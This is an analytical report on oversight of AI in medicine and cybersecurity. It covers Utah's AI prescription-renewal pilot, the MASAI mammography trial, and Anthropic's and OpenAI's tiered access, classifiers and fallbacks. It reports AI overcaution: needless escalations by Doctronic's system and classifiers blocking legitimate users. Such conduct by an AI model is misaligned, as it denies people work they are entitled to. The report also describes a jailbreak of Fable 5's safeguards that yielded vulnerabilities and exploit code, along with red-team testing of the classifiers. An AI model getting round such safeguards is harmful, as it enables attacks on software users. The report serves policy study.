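| False positives (first 80,033 participants) | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The detection figures come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review that reports a 29% increase (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) and no significant rise in false positives over the whole trial. The early figures in the last two rows come from another review, *Augmentation or erosion?*.

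Interval cancers, which appear between a normal screening and the next appointment, are a tougher test. They are typically more aggressive, and their frequency is a central measure of how well screening works, according to the trial's leader, Kristina Lång, quoted by Lund University. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* overstates the result. About 82 women in the AI group had an interval cancer, compared with about 93 in the other group. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, according to epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026). That is consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial did meet its goal of showing that AI support was not meaningfully worse.

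Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found, so for the AI group it is 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. The AI group had 1.4 more detected cancers per 1,000 women but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers, so most of the rise in sensitivity comes from extra detections. Radiologists might have found some of those tumours at the next screening anyway, and others might never have caused harm. An expert panel argues in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* that the benefit is real, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. If the panel is right, the AI group should have fewer cancers at its next screening.

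MASAI did not test whether AI can clear scans alone. Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer by comparing several combinations of readers on the same women. One radiologist plus AI found at least as many cancers as two radiologists (ratio 1.04, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09), and AI alone found about as many (0.98, 0.93 to 1.04). But radiologists also read those scans, so no woman depended on the AI alone.

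### Utah's prescription pilot

In January 2026 an AI system from Doctronic began handling prescription renewals in Utah. State and federal laws technically don't allow this, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

The rules are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. It had a 12-month term and allowed one extension of up to a year. A renewal works like this:

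1. The patient proves their identity and submits a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system matches the patient's name, reads the drug and dose, and checks pharmacy records for a more recent prescription.
3. It asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests.
4. It approves 30, 60 or 90 days' supply or escalates the request to a doctor, for instance because the answers conflict or the dose has changed.

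Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and so can the pharmacist who receives the renewal.

The contract lists about 190 drugs, including birth control and treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. The list leaves out controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. It includes ibuprofen and several similar painkillers, although Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* says that pain drugs are excluded. The system may not start a new treatment or change an existing one.

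Doctors' involvement is supposed to shrink in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the renewal reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5 to 10% of renewals each month, plus escalated cases |

Becker's Hospital Review reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The contract requires only 250 patients in total, which is a much weaker test. With about 190 drugs on the list, that is an average of 1.3 patients per drug, so doctors could finish the first phase without reviewing any prescriptions for some drugs. Even across all drugs, if the AI made a dangerous decision for one patient in 100, doctors would have about an 8% chance of seeing no dangerous decisions in the first 250 patients.

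In the third phase, no doctor would look at most of the renewals the AI approves, whereas in MASAI a radiologist read even the lowest-scoring scans.

### Who is liable

Under a waiver, Utah's licensing regulators agreed not to act against Doctronic for letting AI renew prescriptions, or against a doctor whose name appears on a renewal but who never dealt with the patient. Injured patients can still sue the company, and it must cover any resulting claims against the two state agencies that signed the contract.

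Doctronic's terms of service, however, disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for claims over renewals. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a later set of slides for the state's medical board, lists changes to clarify liability among the improvements to the pilot.

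Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI, but no court has settled who is responsible when such a system makes a mistake. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, said in the law school's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that this was mostly because nobody had asked the courts to decide.

### What the first five months showed

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests and escalated the other 28%. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

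Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended six or seven renewals that the reviewing doctor wasn't ready to approve, and escalated about nine without good reason. The first kind of mistake matters more, because in the third phase those renewals would normally go straight to the pharmacy.

A second doctor then reviewed the disputed renewals. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two doctors considered the renewal appropriate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. This measure is generous because it counts a split decision as approval. The sample was also small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has started an independent review.

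The Doctronic contract sets no minimum rate of agreement between the AI and doctors for moving to the next phase. By contrast, Legion Health, which renews some psychiatric drugs in a later Utah pilot, must exceed 98% agreement in its first 250 cases and 99% in the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's result would fail that test by either count. A partial defence, from the state's slides, is that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If so, 98% may be higher than the rate at which two doctors normally agree, and the state should find out how often doctors disagree before it uses agreement as a pass mark.

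About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. An outside team that tested the system by attacking it found possible weaknesses, but the office considered harm to ordinary users unlikely and noted that the system had hard stops against dispensing controlled substances. The absence of reported incidents is weak evidence that the AI would be safe by itself, since doctors were approving every renewal.

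The benefits are just as uncertain. Supporters point to an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because patients don't take their medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, who co-founded Doctronic, attributes about 30% of the problem to trouble getting a prescription, but he includes patients who can't afford the drug, and a quicker renewal won't help them. On the same status page, the state acknowledged having no robust evidence of benefit yet, only anecdotes about round-the-clock service and support for several languages.

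Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase.

### The medical bodies' objections

John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling for the immediate suspension of the pilot, which they had learned of only after it went live. They argued that every renewal is a chance to adjust a dose or notice a side effect, and that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for years.

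The state refused, and officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that doctors were still approving every renewal and that other medical specialists had vetted the plan. They also promised to involve the board more, and later set up a joint working group with it. The reply is sound for the first phase, but the board's objection applies mainly to the third phase.

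Critics also complained that the system doesn't require a patient's full medical record. The pharmacy data show which drugs a patient has collected, but not test results, blood pressure or a hospital's decision to stop a drug. In its May memo, the state answered that ordinary renewals are often made with no more information. Doctors covering for a colleague approve requests from a queue with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill from their own records. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so requiring a full record would exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and record why patients decline.

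That comparison is partly fair, but the office conceded that a full record matters most in long-term illness. It also argued that the drug list already excluded the medicines for which a record would be most useful. Yet the list includes metformin and several statins, and in the same memo the office listed kidney tests as relevant to metformin and liver tests to statins.

The American College of Physicians (2026) objected that agreement between the AI and its reviewers doesn't prove the AI is safe on its own. It wanted independent, peer-reviewed studies of whether the AI misses clinically important problems. This is the strongest of the objections, because Doctronic's reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a symptom, the doctor could agree with it and both could be wrong.

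Other critics worry about where the pilots are heading. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, warned that human review would become occasional instead of continuous. Mello used the term "scope creep" to describe how a small, cautious use of AI can grow into a much larger one. In October 2026 Utah added three pilots, including one for first acne prescriptions (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). All three could eventually provide care without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, 2026). In April the state had reassured the medical board that Doctronic's system could not start new prescriptions. That remains true of Doctronic, but the acne pilot allows another AI system to start them.

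### Automation bias and alert fatigue

The American College of Physicians also raised the problem of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, 12 of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but about 45% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 80% to 20%.

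Real screening software makes mistakes less often than this fake one did, so the experiment doesn't show how many cancers radiologists would miss in practice. But a more reliable system could make the problem worse, since reviewers who rarely see a mistake have less reason to look for one. MASAI's radiologists used the software's decision support, so the trial's results include any automation bias. ScreenTrustCAD avoided the problem by hiding the AI's results from the radiologists until they had read the scans. Doctronic's reviewers began with the AI's recommendation, which may have inflated the 91% agreement rate.

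Alert fatigue is almost the opposite problem. People who see too many warnings start to ignore them, including the important ones. Ancker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue*, analysed the records of 112 primary care clinicians whose software displayed reminders about patients' care. With each additional reminder during a visit, clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept one. The study was observational, and patients who trigger many reminders may have more complicated needs. Still, it suggests that unnecessary escalations take up doctors' time and may also make them less likely to act on the necessary ones.

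Doctronic could reduce alert fatigue by making its system less cautious. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would loosen the safeguard unless the company also showed that the system still caught requests that needed a doctor. Utah's AI office said it was in no hurry to reduce overcaution.

### When escalation adds safety

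Escalation prevents a mistake only if the score sends that case to a reviewer and the reviewer catches it. If the software makes *E* mistakes, the score sends a share *s* of them to a reviewer, and the reviewer catches a share *r* of those, then *E* × (1 − *s* × *r*) mistakes remain. For example, if the software makes 100 dangerous mistakes in 10,000 cases and escalates 1,000 cases, the number that remain depends on how many of the 100 mistakes are among the escalated cases and how many of those the reviewer catches.

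| Share of mistakes escalated | Share of those caught | Mistakes that remain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 92 |
| 90% | 80% | 28 |
| 90% | 20% | 82 |

In the first row, the score picks cases no better than chance, and even careful reviewers help little. In the last row, the score is excellent, but the reviewers perform like the inexperienced radiologists who received wrong suggestions. The reviewers' workload is the same in all three rows, so the number of cases they review is a poor measure of safety.

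To catch mistakes, reviewers need enough time for each case and evidence that doesn't come only from the software. A radiologist has the whole mammogram, but a doctor checking one of Doctronic's renewals may have only the AI's interview and the pharmacy record. Reviewers also need the authority to say no. Doctronic's doctors can refuse a renewal, but their employer wants its system to approve more renewals, which is a good reason for the state's independent review.

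Using the score to find the software's own mistakes is harder, because an AI system may report high confidence in a case it gets wrong and then not refer it to a doctor. Fixed rules can catch some of these cases because they don't depend on the AI's confidence. For three drugs that can cause dangerous bleeding, Utah's May memo proposed asking patients about bruising, recent surgery and similar signs before every renewal, and any "yes" would send the request to a doctor. Patients can't report a problem they don't know about, such as failing kidneys, so the office also wanted a doctor's visit after about 90 days and current laboratory results on file. It proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list.

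## Claude Fable and Claude Mythos: one model with two levels of access

Utah's prescription system passes doubtful requests to a doctor. Similarly, when a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, the public version, a less capable AI model answers instead. Anthropic also offers Fable 5's underlying model to vetted specialist customers as Claude Mythos 5, with some of the classifiers lifted. The company changed both arrangements several times during 2026.

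### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model of the same class, and kept it off general sale because attackers could have used it. Through Project Glasswing, about 50 organizations could test the model on their own products and fix the flaws it found. They included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026).

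On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of Anthropic's partners could affect more than 100 million people. It also says that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need tools this powerful. The 200 partners were a tiny fraction of these, but fixing a flaw in widely used software protects everyone who runs it.

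The restriction was bound to lose value over time. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards. The FAA could wait for evidence that engines were reliable before it allowed longer routes, but the time Anthropic had depended on how quickly its competitors caught up.

### Flaws found and attacks prevented

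By June the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. That figure doesn't measure the harm the programme prevented, because finding a flaw prevents an attack only if the flaw is real, somebody fixes it in time, and an attacker would otherwise have used it. To illustrate with invented numbers, if 90% of 10,000 flaws were real, organizations fixed half of those in time, and attackers would otherwise have exploited one in 100 of the fixed flaws, the programme would have prevented 45 attacks. At one in 1,000, it would have prevented four or five.

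Nobody has published these shares, but Anthropic said that the slow part was now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws rather than finding them. A long list of unpatched flaws would also be dangerous if it leaked.

Even a reliable count of prevented attacks would measure the benefit of giving defenders the model, not the benefit of keeping it from everyone else. Under a general release, defenders would have found many of the same flaws, but attackers would have been looking too. The effect of the restriction is the number of extra attacks that a general release would have allowed, which no one can observe directly. Researchers could roughly estimate the benefit to defenders by checking whether, between April and June, attackers exploited fewer new flaws in the software of the first 50 partner organizations than in that of the next 150. But serious attacks are rare, and Anthropic chose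 the first group for its importance, so the comparison might not mean much.

### The June release

On May 28 Anthropic said it had made "swift progress" on safeguards and would release models with Mythos-level abilities to all customers within weeks (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks*, 2026). Five days later Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed strong enough safeguards and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. On June 9 it released Fable 5 and called the safeguards robust enough for general use.

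Anthropic had evidence for that judgement, though some of it was incomplete. Outsiders who were offered a reward spent more than 1,000 hours trying to break the cyber classifiers and found no universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful tasks. However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test. Anthropic conceded that it probably could not rule out universal jailbreaks, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough that the company would notice an attacker in time.

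The launch created two levels of access, and Anthropic planned a third arrangement for biologists.

| Version | Who may use it | Cybersecurity requests | Biology and chemistry requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Everyone | Fall back to a weaker model | Mostly fall back |
| Mythos 5 for cyber defence | Glasswing partners | Answered | Safeguards remain |
| Planned access for biology | Selected researchers | Fall back | Answered |

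A partner therefore got only the abilities its work required. A virologist, for example, does not need to write exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw).

The classifiers also screen for distillation, which means collecting a model's answers at scale to train a competing model. The fallback model at launch was Claude Opus 4.8, and users got a notice whenever it answered instead. Anthropic's head of product management, Dianne Penn, gave the example of a college student who asks for help finding vulnerabilities in software and gets Opus's answer, according to teiss' *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability*.

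Users lose very little when the fallback answers an easy question. Opus can presumably explain natural selection in giraffes about as well as Fable can. Users lose the most on difficult work, where they would notice the difference between the models.

### The safety margin

Many of the false positives were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) divides cyber requests into benign, ambiguous and clearly harmful. The classifier blocks the ambiguous and harmful requests, plus a band of probably benign ones that Anthropic calls the safety margin. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

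The margin catches harmful requests that look slightly more innocent than they are. It also makes small jailbreaks less harmful. A trick that gets a user just past the classifier's boundary probably yields a harmless answer, because the dangerous requests lie further inside the blocked area. The drawback is that the company knowingly blocks legitimate users.

AI researchers objected to this within two days of the launch, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Anthropic replied that a cautious filter let everyone else have the model sooner, and said it would reduce false positives as it improved the classifiers.

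### What the 5% average hides

Anthropic's early data showed a fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions. The burden was small for most users, but that figure is an average over all users, few of whom work in the blocked fields.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that biologists and security workers account for 30 of 1,000 sessions, and that 27 of those 30 involve a fallback, as do 10 of the other 970. The overall rate is 3.7%, which is below 5%, but the rate for the specialists is 90%. Outsiders could judge the burden only if Anthropic published the rate by profession, or at least by subject.

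Counting sessions has other drawbacks. A day-long programming session with one fallback counts the same as a single question that falls back, even though the second user got no answer from Fable. The rate can also improve because users leave, since a biologist who gives up on Fable after a week no longer adds to the count.

Because Fable and Mythos share one model, Anthropic can give both versions the same tasks and compare their scores. This measures the burden of the safeguards more directly than a drug regulator can measure the burden of a REMS. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, the next version of Mythos scored 60.9% and the matching Fable 55.8%, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. The gap of about five points suggests that the safeguards interrupted ordinary technical work as well as hacking. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a gap of only 0.7 points on a science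 test (75.3% and 74.6%) for the versions current in November. These scores are also averages, and a test with few biology tasks doesn't measure how much the safeguards hinder a biologist.

### The export-control order

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government placed export controls on both versions, restricting who could receive them. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

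The June 12 order barred foreign nationals from using the models, inside or outside the United States. The ban also applied to Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, the company suspended both models for everyone.

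On June 26 the government approved the return of Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, for a set of US organizations, five days before Fable 5 returned. Mythos 5 probably came back first because Anthropic already knew who those users were. Vetting is usually a burden on the people who go through it, but in this case it probably shortened their wait.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order an escalation in the use of export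 controls, and advised AI companies to consider whether they need to determine their users' nationality.

Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also flagged harmless requests more often during routine programming. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

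How much harm the shutdown prevented depends on what the bypass could do. Anthropic reported that several less capable models, including some from competitors, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. All users lost the model for 19 days, and programmers then faced more false positives. If Anthropic is right, these measures blocked help that was available elsewhere. Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, but its finding is specific enough for others to check. Officials did not have this finding when they issued the order, because the joint review of Amazon's report took about two weeks.

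Anthropic has since proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a technique on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could discover it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. An agreed scale could give AI companies the predictability that shutdown thresholds gave aircraft manufacturers, but so far the proposal includes no thresholds at which a government should restrict a model.

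### Fewer blocks: more accurate or less strict?

Anthropic relaxed its biology filter in August and its cyber filter in September. The August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic first rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that define what it should block. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the new rules, and Anthropic then produced new training data and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 now answers questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to an Opus model, which by then was Opus 5.

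Anthropic illustrates the change with a diagram in which the boundary moves through the safety margin, towards the dual-use requests. By that account the update was partly a loosening, since the company gave up some of its margin. It also says the classifier had become better at subtle distinctions, which would be a gain in accuracy. The missing catch rates would show how much of each took place, and a fairly simple test could supply them:

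1. Experts assemble a fixed set of requests and label each one harmful, dual-use or benign. Some of the harmful requests should look like ordinary research.
2. The old and the new classifier both process the whole set.
3. Testers try to get past each classifier for the same number of hours.
4. The company publishes the share of harmful and dual-use requests that each version caught, along with the share of benign requests that each one blocked.

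If the new version catches fewer harmful requests, Anthropic should also test the old version with its threshold raised until both versions block the same number of benign requests. If the new version catches more harmful requests than the old one at that threshold, it is more accurate as well as looser. About 430 harmful requests per version would usually be enough to detect a fall in the catch rate from 95% to 90%.

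In August, Anthropic applied the 85% figure to all biology fallbacks across its products, but in September it applied the figure to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the August description is correct, and the classifier still blocks every dual-use request it blocked before, then dual-use and harmful requests together made up at most 15% of the original fallbacks, and the rest were harmless.

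In September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and said that the model's cyber safeguards would intervene about 60% less often in an average session of Claude Code, its programming tool. The announcement also describes this as 60% fewer false positives, which is misleading because part of the reduction came from loosening the safeguards, not from making the classifier more accurate. Anthropic began letting everybody use the model to find vulnerabilities, a task it had given in June as an example of an ambiguous request that the classifier was supposed to block.

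Loosening the block may still have been sensible. Most of what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do in June was find vulnerabilities, and Anthropic's tests showed that weaker models could do that too. Blocking something that attackers can easily get elsewhere mainly hinders defenders, much as the limits on cold tablets came to hinder mainly people with colds. Fable 5.1 still hands over requests to write exploits, simulate attacks or search compiled programs for flaws. But the announcement contains no estimate of how much attackers gained from the change.

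### Results without access to the model

In August Anthropic also extended the benefits of Mythos 5 to more defenders without giving them direct access to it. Companies can scan their own code with Claude Security, which runs on Mythos and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. A person has to review each fix before anyone applies it. Anthropic is working with security firms on similar products that return a patch or an alert. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that users of these tools can't ask the model for an exploit because they can't prompt it directly.

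As with natalizumab, users never take the product home, but they do keep the results of a scan. Anthropic limits the tool to code that the customer owns. Anybody can copy open-source code, however, so a dishonest customer could scan a program that thousands of others use and keep the list of flaws. The restriction therefore depends on how well Anthropic checks ownership.

### The Cyber Verification Program

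People who need to steer the model themselves have to apply. The earlier Cyber Verification Program had a single level and covered only Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. On October 6, Anthropic replaced it with three tiers, all of which include Mythos (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Anthropic's help page, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), sets out the terms.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Users allowed | Target for a decision |
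|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized simulated attacks, writing exploits | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | 25 | None |

Applicants must provide more proof for more dangerous levels of access. An individual applying for Defense Access shows a government photo ID, describes the work, and may have to take a live selfie. A company gives its registration details. A testing firm applying for Red Team Access needs evidence an outsider can verify, such as an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A small firm without either can instead offer a registration at least a year old, public information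 about its services, two certified testers, and evidence of recent work. In-house teams must confirm that someone with authority over the system approves every test in advance. Anthropic reviews Specialized Access applications with the US government.

Anthropic relies on applicants' word for some conditions. Organizations "attest" that they use multi-factor login, for example, and at the higher tiers that they run background checks. Fentanyl's manufacturers also relied on signed statements, with poor results. But Anthropic's software can enforce several other rules. A team's workspace stays inactive until its settings meet the requirements, and if an organization that uses Anthropic's developer console exceeds its seat limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until it complies. Access keys for Defense Access must currently expire within seven days, which limits how long a thief could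 use a stolen one. From December 15, the tier will not allow these keys.

Approval covers only an organization's own systems. A security firm needs separate permission to use Claude for clients, who may receive finished work but may not prompt the model or see its raw output. Every tier prohibits extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data, and attacks that cause physical damage or knock a service offline.

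Members normally have to let Anthropic keep their data, for 30 days in the case of Mythos, so that it can look for misuse, which a shop cannot do after a sale. Business customers disliked this rule when Anthropic introduced it for Fable and Mythos in June. Some now have an exemption, and the company is preparing a system in which customers store the data themselves. Automated monitoring will continue under that system, but by default the customer will do any human review. If an employee misused the model, the organization would then be investigating itself, much as fentanyl's manufacturers had to police their own sales.

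The help page gives target times for decisions but no figures for applications refused, members removed or accounts stolen. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can estimate how often the programme's access reaches people who shouldn't have it.

### Biologists waited longer

Anthropic said on June 9 that some biomedical researchers would get access within weeks. According to its *Expanding support for scientists*, in late August it had only just enrolled the first participants, and everyone else in biology and chemistry was still limited to Opus models. Professionals can now apply through the resulting Life Sciences Verification Program to use Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with safeguards designed for research and drug development. Safeguards for other subjects stay in place. Anthropic developed the access to Mythos with the US government.

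Anthropic's own results suggest what other scientists lost. The company reported that Mythos 5 made parts of drug design about ten times faster for its protein experts. Nearly half of the proteins that Mythos 5.1 designed to attach to a chosen target did so in laboratory tests, compared with a typical 10 to 15%. Other scientists still had Opus, so neither result measures their loss exactly. *Claude accelerates protein design*, which Anthropic published while the block was in force, describes results from a combination of Mythos and Opus models. In a later protein-design test, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6%.

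If the two models are that close, neither a biologist who can use Opus freely nor a malicious user loses much on this task. A fallback to Opus therefore protects the public only if Opus has good safeguards of its own. The fallback's value depends on the gap between the models, so Anthropic has to check that gap every time it improves the weaker one.

Outsiders have seen less evidence about the biological danger than about the cyber danger. The launch announcement describes several outside tests of the cyber classifiers but none of the biology classifiers. Its main evidence of biological danger was a test in which the models predicted how genetic changes would affect the shell of a harmless virus used in gene therapy. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics supplied unpublished data, so the models could not have memorized the answers. However, Anthropic describes the task as the simplest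 of its kind. For version 5.1, Anthropic added an exercise that paired PhD-level biologists with AI experts. It also points to the specialists who commented on its August rules and to its work with the government.

Full publication could help the people Anthropic is worried about, so some secrecy is reasonable. Independent biologists could avoid most of that risk by reviewing the material confidentially and publishing only their verdict. Until such a review exists, researchers who lose access cannot tell whether the block is justified, and the public cannot tell whether the August update was safe.

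### Who controls access

Anthropic reserves the right to "review, narrow, or withdraw program access at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies. A rejected applicant can try again after seven days, but the help page mentions no appeal outside the company. The REMS law requires the FDA to justify its restrictions publicly, but security workers and biologists have no comparable protection.

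Anthropic also has a commercial interest in some of these decisions, because it sells Claude Security while deciding which security firms may offer products and services based on its programme. The rule against using a REMS to block generic drugs addresses the same conflict. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has abused its position, but applicants have to trust that it won't.

Anthropic has asked for binding rules that apply equally to all leading developers, and for a "durable, transparent process" whenever the government intervenes in a release. The June order shows why it wants such a process. The government can change who has access as abruptly as a company can, and access now depends on both. Glasswing admitted organizations from more than 15 countries in June, but when Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only US organizations could use it while Anthropic discussed access for the others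 with the government.

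## GPT-6 Astra: delayed release and tiered access to cyber capabilities

OpenAI also gives vetted security workers more help with hacking than it gives the public. In August 2026 it slowed work on its next model, GPT-6 Astra, because the model might be able to break into well-protected computer systems by itself. About four weeks later it released Astra but kept the most advanced hacking help for a small group of testers.

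### High and Critical capability

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous cyber ability. The stricter one mentions zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice | Put strong safeguards against misuse in place before release, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company |
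| Critical | Develop zero-day exploits in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards, which must apply during development as well as after release |

The framework concerns harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An internal group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees their decisions. OpenAI therefore judges its own models, whereas a drug company needs the FDA's approval.

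When OpenAI wrote this version of the framework, it had not yet specified what safeguards a Critical model would need, so the framework required it to stop work on any such model. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It then paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet a new set of security requirements. This followed the framework only if the new requirements counted as the safeguards it had left unspecified. Outsiders cannot easily judge this, because OpenAI has published only a summary of the internal report on Astra's safeguards.

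### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI began vetting security workers in February 2026 with a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The user may want to fix their own code or attack someone else's, and the request looks the same either way. The company therefore decided to consider who was asking as well as what they asked for. It also expected other developers to offer similar models soon, some of which anyone could download, and wanted defenders to have a head start.

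Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) reports that by April OpenAI planned to base access on how far it trusted a user and what the work required. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 at three levels: the standard version, a less restricted version for verified defenders, and a specialized model for authorized attacks. On August 10 it reorganized the programme, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers.

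OpenAI protects its public models against cyber misuse by filtering requests and answers and by training the models to refuse. Daybreak Blue removes the filters' blocks on security work but uses the same general-purpose model, which still refuses some requests. Daybreak Red provides models trained specifically for security work, which refuse much less often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed two kinds of security task.

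| Task | Sol, standard | Sol with Blue | Astra, standard | Astra with Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating an attack | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Defenders write such exploits to decide which flaws to fix first, but without Blue they would get one from Astra only about 2% of the time. With Blue, both models completed every task that involved finding, analysing and patching flaws.

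The Blue tier makes little difference to the most dangerous requests, such as requests for exploit chains or login bypasses. Sol completed 1.5% of these by default and 2% with Blue, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialized model available through the Red tier, completed 95%. These tests show that the tiers control what the models will do, but they don't measure whether OpenAI admits the right people.

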